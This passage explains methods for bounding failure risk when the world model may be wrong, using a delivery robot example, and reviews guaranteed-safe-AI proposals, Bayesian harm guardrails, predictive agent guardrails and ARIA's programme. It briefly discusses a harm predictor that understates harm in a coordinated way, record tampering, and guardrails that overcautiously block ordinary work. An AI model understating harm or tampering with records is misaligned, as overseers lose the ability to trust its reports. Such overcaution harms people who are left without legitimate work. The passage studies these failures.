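The company can look for the places where the error is largest instead of bounding it everywhere. To find them, He and colleagues suggest density-ratio estimation, which estimates the likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x) from samples of real and simulated scenarios. Engineers could then improve the simulator where the ratio is far from 1.

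A common way to estimate the ratio is to train a program to tell real trips from simulated ones, using equal numbers of both. If the program gives a trip probability c of being real, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). Suppose scaffolding appears in 400 of 100,000 real trips and 100 of 100,000 simulated ones. A well-trained program gives trips past scaffolding a c of 0.8, so the ratio is 4, which means the simulator shows scaffolding only a quarter as often as it appears in real trips. Irrelevant details, such as the texture of the paving, can again mislead the program.

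The estimated ratio is least reliable for the rare failures that matter most, because there are so few examples to compare. With *a* real examples and *b* simulated ones, its relative error is roughly √(1/a + 1/b). For 400 real and 100 simulated examples, that is 11 percent. For a hazard with four real examples and one simulated, it is over 100 percent. An open hatch would appear in about one of the 100,000 real trips and in none of the simulated ones. If the recordings contain no open hatch, the program will still return a ratio when shown one, but the result will depend on how the program extrapolates.

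The model can still help the company decide where to test. Badithela and colleagues propose concentrating real trials where the gap between simulation and reality is larger. If scaffolding occurs on 0.4 percent of real trips and the robot passes it 1,000 times without a failure, trips with scaffolding contribute at most 0.004 × 0.003, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, to the overall failure rate. The same 1,000 trials spread over all trips would only limit the overall rate to 0.003. But the other 99.6 percent of trips still need a separate bound, and they include most of the open hatches.

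## Bounds when it is unknown which model is right

Every bound on a failure rate comes out of a calculation, and the calculation may be wrong. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, when experts calculate that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, the figure holds only if their argument is sound. To get the probability of the catastrophe itself, we also have to allow for a flaw:

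Pr(catastrophe) = Pr(catastrophe | sound) × Pr(sound) + Pr(catastrophe | flawed) × Pr(flawed).

The vertical bar means "given that". Pr stands for a reasonable degree of belief, whereas P(A) is a frequency in the world.

Suppose the calculated risk is 10⁻⁹, the argument behind it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The total risk is then 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or just over 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times the calculated risk. The possible flaw accounts for 99.9 percent of this total, so a much lower calculated risk would hardly change it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same allowance for a flaw, the total risk would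 still be about 10⁻⁶.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is so close to zero, a flaw in the calculation probably means that the true risk is higher, because practically any other value is higher. For a calculated risk of 10 percent, the same allowance for a flaw would change the total only to 9.99 percent.

Suppose the delivery robot's company sees a 10 percent chance that its simulator omits a hazard that raises the failure rate from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The expected failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶, within the city's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶. This average is the right number for weighing costs against benefits, but it is not an upper bound, because the true rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ if the simulator does omit the hazard.

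### How often careful calculations are wrong

Analysts have to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed from the track record of similar arguments. Ord and colleagues start with a large database of biomedical papers, of which journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be 1 to 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the retraction rate is a lower limit on the rate of flawed papers. For arithmetic errors, they look at hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases even though lives depend on it. Risk analysts have more time to check, so Ord and colleagues consider an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation reasonable.

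Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. A 1999 analysis calculated that RHIC, an American accelerator, had a chance below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation of turning the Earth into "strange matter". The argument took around 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated bound.

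Ord and colleagues also separate the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations:

Pr(sound) = Pr(theory adequate) × Pr(model adequate | theory adequate) × Pr(calculations correct).

The missing hatch is a fault in the model. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, had a similar fault. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

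Rates from medicine and physics are weak evidence of how often learned simulators omit a hazard. The company could use its own track record instead, but that record would be short. Even if none of 20 earlier simulators had an important gap, the chance that the next one has one could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The risk given a flaw is even harder to estimate, because many flaws are harmless. For example, in 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected calculation put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original limit.

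A second argument makes it less likely that the whole safety case fails, provided it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Two simulators that learned from the same recordings are not independent, but a simulator and a survey of the streets would be closer to it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of powerful AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their proposal has three components:

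- a world model, which here means any mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, learned or not;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained black-box simulator like the robot's is near the bottom. Models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and models formally verified against the laws of physics rank higher still. For complicated surroundings, they expect AI to write much of the model, preferably as programs that people can read.

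Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model will be uncertain. Where there is a basis for assigning probabilities, the verifier can use many models, each with a weight. Where there is no such basis, as with much of human behaviour, the world model can contain a set of possible behaviours without weights, and the proof must hold for every one of them. This set resembles an ambiguity set, except that its limits come from a description of what people can do.

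For example, suppose pedestrians can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second and the robot takes a second to stop. The robot must then brake whenever somebody is within 2 metres of the ground it would cover while stopping. The proof requires no data on how often people step in front of robots. But on a crowded pavement the robot would hardly move, and the proof doesn't cover a cyclist riding at 6 metres per second.

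The proposal also includes a simple correction for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification that holds in the model for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound has the same form as Lobel and Parr's, and the user still has to supply ε.

### Weighting theories by their fit to the data

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the proposal, worked with Cohen and other colleagues on a bound for the case where nobody knows which model is right (*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, 2024). The paper starts from a list of candidate theories. Each theory gives a probability for everything that can be observed, and a probability hᵢ that the action under consideration causes harm. Each also has a prior weight for how plausible it is before any data come in. After each observation, a program multiplies every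 theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The resulting weights, wᵢ, are the posterior.

The weighted average of the hᵢ is the natural estimate of harm, but it is too low if the true theory is pessimistic and has little weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic by choosing the one with the largest product wᵢhᵢ.

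For independent observations, they prove that the harm probability under this cautious theory is eventually at least as high as the true one. The proof uses a known result that the true theory eventually has the largest weight. Suppose the true theory has weight w\* and harm probability h\*, and the cautious theory has weight w and harm probability h. Because of how the cautious theory is chosen, wh is at least w\*h\*. So once w\* is at least w, h must be at least h\*.

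When failures are rare, a bound that holds only eventually can be too low for a long time. Suppose the company considers two theories of a city. In one, hatches never stand open and the failure probability is 10⁻⁶. In the other, which is true, the robot meets an open hatch on 1 trip in 100,000 and the failure probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The company gives them prior weights of 99 and 1 percent. The products of weight and failure probability are 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, so the cautious theory is the one without open hatches, and the supposed bound of 10⁻⁶ is eleven times too low. It stays too low until the robot meets an open hatch, which takes 100,000 trips on average.

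A rival that allows for some hatches loses weight more gradually. Each observation increases the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's weight to the rival's, on average by the KL divergence of the truth from the rival. If the rival's probability for hatches is 10⁻⁷, this increase averages 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per trip, so overcoming odds of 99 to 1 takes about 130,000 trips.

### Data that depend on earlier actions

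When a machine chooses its own actions, its observations are rarely independent. The true theory's posterior probability then might not approach 1, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior probability.

To see why, let w be the true theory's present weight and M(z) the average probability that all the theories give to an observation z, weighted by their posterior. Observing z changes w to wP(z)/M(z). Since z comes from P, the average of 1/w after the observation is

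Σ P(z) × M(z)/[wP(z)],

which is at most 1/w because the M(z) add up to 1. So 1/w never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price had a probability above δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ, an investor could buy the share, wait for that to happen and expect a profit. But nobody can expect to profit from a price that never rises on average.

The true harm probability is therefore at most the largest wᵢhᵢ divided by the product of δ and the true theory's prior weight. In the city with hatches, with δ at 5 percent and a prior weight of 0.01, the bound is 9.9 × 10⁻⁷/(0.05 × 0.01), or about 0.002. This is valid but nearly 200 times too high, and with a smaller prior weight the bound could easily exceed 1.

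A better bound uses a set of credible theories. The program ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability.

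In the example, α must be just under 0.0005. The theory with hatches starts in the set, so the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is exactly the true rate. The theory leaves the set only after about 300,000 trips without a hatch. The rule of three requires the same number of trips to show that hatches are rarer than 1 in 100,000.

This protection makes the bound too cautious in a city where hatches never stand open. There the bound also stays at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the first 300,000 trips, above the city's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶. A guardrail, which is a program that blocks any action whose estimated risk is too high, would therefore block every trip, and the robot would never collect the data that could bring the bound below the limit. The company would have to get the data another way, for example by sending people out with cameras. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour,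 but they list excessive caution among the open problems.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which an agent could play up to 25 times. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average payout of each arm, so there were 1,024 theories, all with the same prior weight. If a single payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. The threshold was roughly the average payout of the best arm, so an agent seeking high payouts also tended to choose dangerous arms.

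The agent played 10,000 games with each guardrail at several risk limits. With α close to 0, the credible set was large and the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely stepped in and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain weighted average, sometimes better on both reward and deaths and sometimes worse on both.

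Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10 percent risk of death per action. If every action carried that risk, the agent would have a 93 percent chance of dying within 25 actions.

The theorem guarantees that the harm estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. For 95 percent confidence, α must be below 0.00005, and from about 0.001 upwards the theorem guarantees nothing. In practice, the estimates at larger values of α were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of the safer arms. For arms that exploded half the time, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low, so the guardrail was least reliable when the danger was high.

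### When every candidate omits the hatch

All of these bounds require the true theory to be on the list with a prior weight above zero. If it isn't, and the observations are independent, the posterior weight concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. These may predict ordinary trips very well.

Suppose the company has fifty simulators that differ in how pedestrians behave and how well the wheels grip. Their failure rates range from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and none of them includes open hatches. The credible set can't give a bound above 2 × 10⁻⁶, whatever the weights are, so the city would permit the robot even though it fails too often. More recordings without hatches would only make the company more confident in one of the fifty. Because the weights always add up to 1, they measure only how plausible each simulator is relative to the others and can't show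 that all of them are wrong.

When a recording shows an open hatch, every candidate gives it a probability of zero, so the posterior is undefined, which should at least alert the engineers. But if the simulators allow for occasional camera faults, the program will treat the hatch as a bad image and continue running.

The argument of Ord and colleagues therefore also applies to the Bayesian bound. If there is a 10 percent chance that the true theory is missing from the list, we can only say that a bound with 95 percent confidence holds with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. The company could add a theory called "something else", but it would then have to estimate how probable the data are under that theory and how much harm to expect from it, and nobody has a good basis for either estimate.

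A wrong theory can also fit the records better than the true one, even when both are on the list. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether "harm" means that harm occurred or that somebody recorded it. They fit the data equally well until the recording fails, and then the wrong one fits better. For instance, a robot that falls into a hatch may lose its connection, and the log may show a lost signal instead of a failure. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay in the credible set until the first such error, and the guardrail can treat tampering with the records as a harm in itself. The delivery company could count every lost signal as a failure.

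In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address another danger, that the program estimating the harm might pursue its own goals. They bound the probability that training produces a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way. The bound is the largest share of such predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by a factor for how much training might favour them. They argue that both numbers are small but do not measure them. The guarantee is relative to the posterior, and they leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards, so even a perfectly honest predictor could approve the robot if its data contained no hatches.

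### Can a world model of an open-ended setting be good enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI concentrate on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three components only move the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time directly working out which threats to worry about. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson recommends extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, and notes that engineers have known the practical limits of verification for decades. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, asks how anyone could construct a set of models certain to cover human psychology.

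Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of this, and reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. This helps because a city engineer who reads the company's list of hazards may notice that it omits hatches, which nobody could learn from a neural network's parameters. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and the engineer may overlook the hatches too.

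They also argue that if AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because a plan needs only one route to succeed and an AI system can correct its course as it acts, while a guarantee has to cover every route to harm in advance.

Their more practical replies are to start with narrow tasks and to watch for signs that the model is wrong. A machine that makes DNA to order could come with a proof that it can't produce certain pathogens, and such a proof requires no model of human society. For open-ended tasks, a monitor would compare observations with the world model and switch to a simpler backup system when they disagree. Developers could also limit a guarantee to a short period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. Like the earlier correction based on prediction errors,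 this would help with a hatch only if the warning came in time.

### Guardrails that predict consequences

Developers have begun to build a looser version of the idea for AI agents that use computers. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model as the world model to predict the risks of an agent's next action, and prompts the agent to revise dangerous actions. SafePred improved safety in tests, but weaker language models often classified reasonable exploration as high risk.

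Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested such guardrails with four language models acting as agents. On office-style computer tasks, a guardrail that could block actions raised the safety scores of all four by 3 to 10 points out of 100. It also lowered task completion for three of them, by up to 8 points, and required processing over six times as much text. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20 to 33 percent for one agent and fell for the other three.

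The predictions often missed risks, especially several steps ahead, even when their overall accuracy was good. For one agent, Zhao and colleagues replaced the prediction with the actual result of trying the action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score stayed at about 85, so better predictions alone were not enough. When they inverted the predictions instead, the score rose to 90, but task completion fell from 82 to 14. An agent that gets hardly anything done is rarely unsafe, so a safety score means little without a measure of useful work.

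### What ARIA built and dropped

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. As of April 2025, nine teams were to develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees in applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team has since modelled pharmaceutical supply chains, after interviewing more than 80 people who work in them.

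In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to build and use the formal models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI had advanced faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the cancelled work went to open-source tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped the planned second round of physical applications, though the existing projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight cybersecurity projects, funded with £22 million in total, that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

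Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a second reason for the change in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers, and she thinks timely international consensus on this is less likely than before. Neither reason is that world models of open-ended settings proved too inaccurate, because the programme changed direction before it could find out whether they were.

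Another comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls better software security welcome but "not really an AI safety agenda". Software is still a sensible place to start, because a program's code already describes most of what the program can do. Engineers have formally verified seL4, the core of an operating system, which withstood testers' sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter. AI may now make such proofs much easier to produce. Ammann expects that trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. Assumptions can fail even for software. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had not covered.
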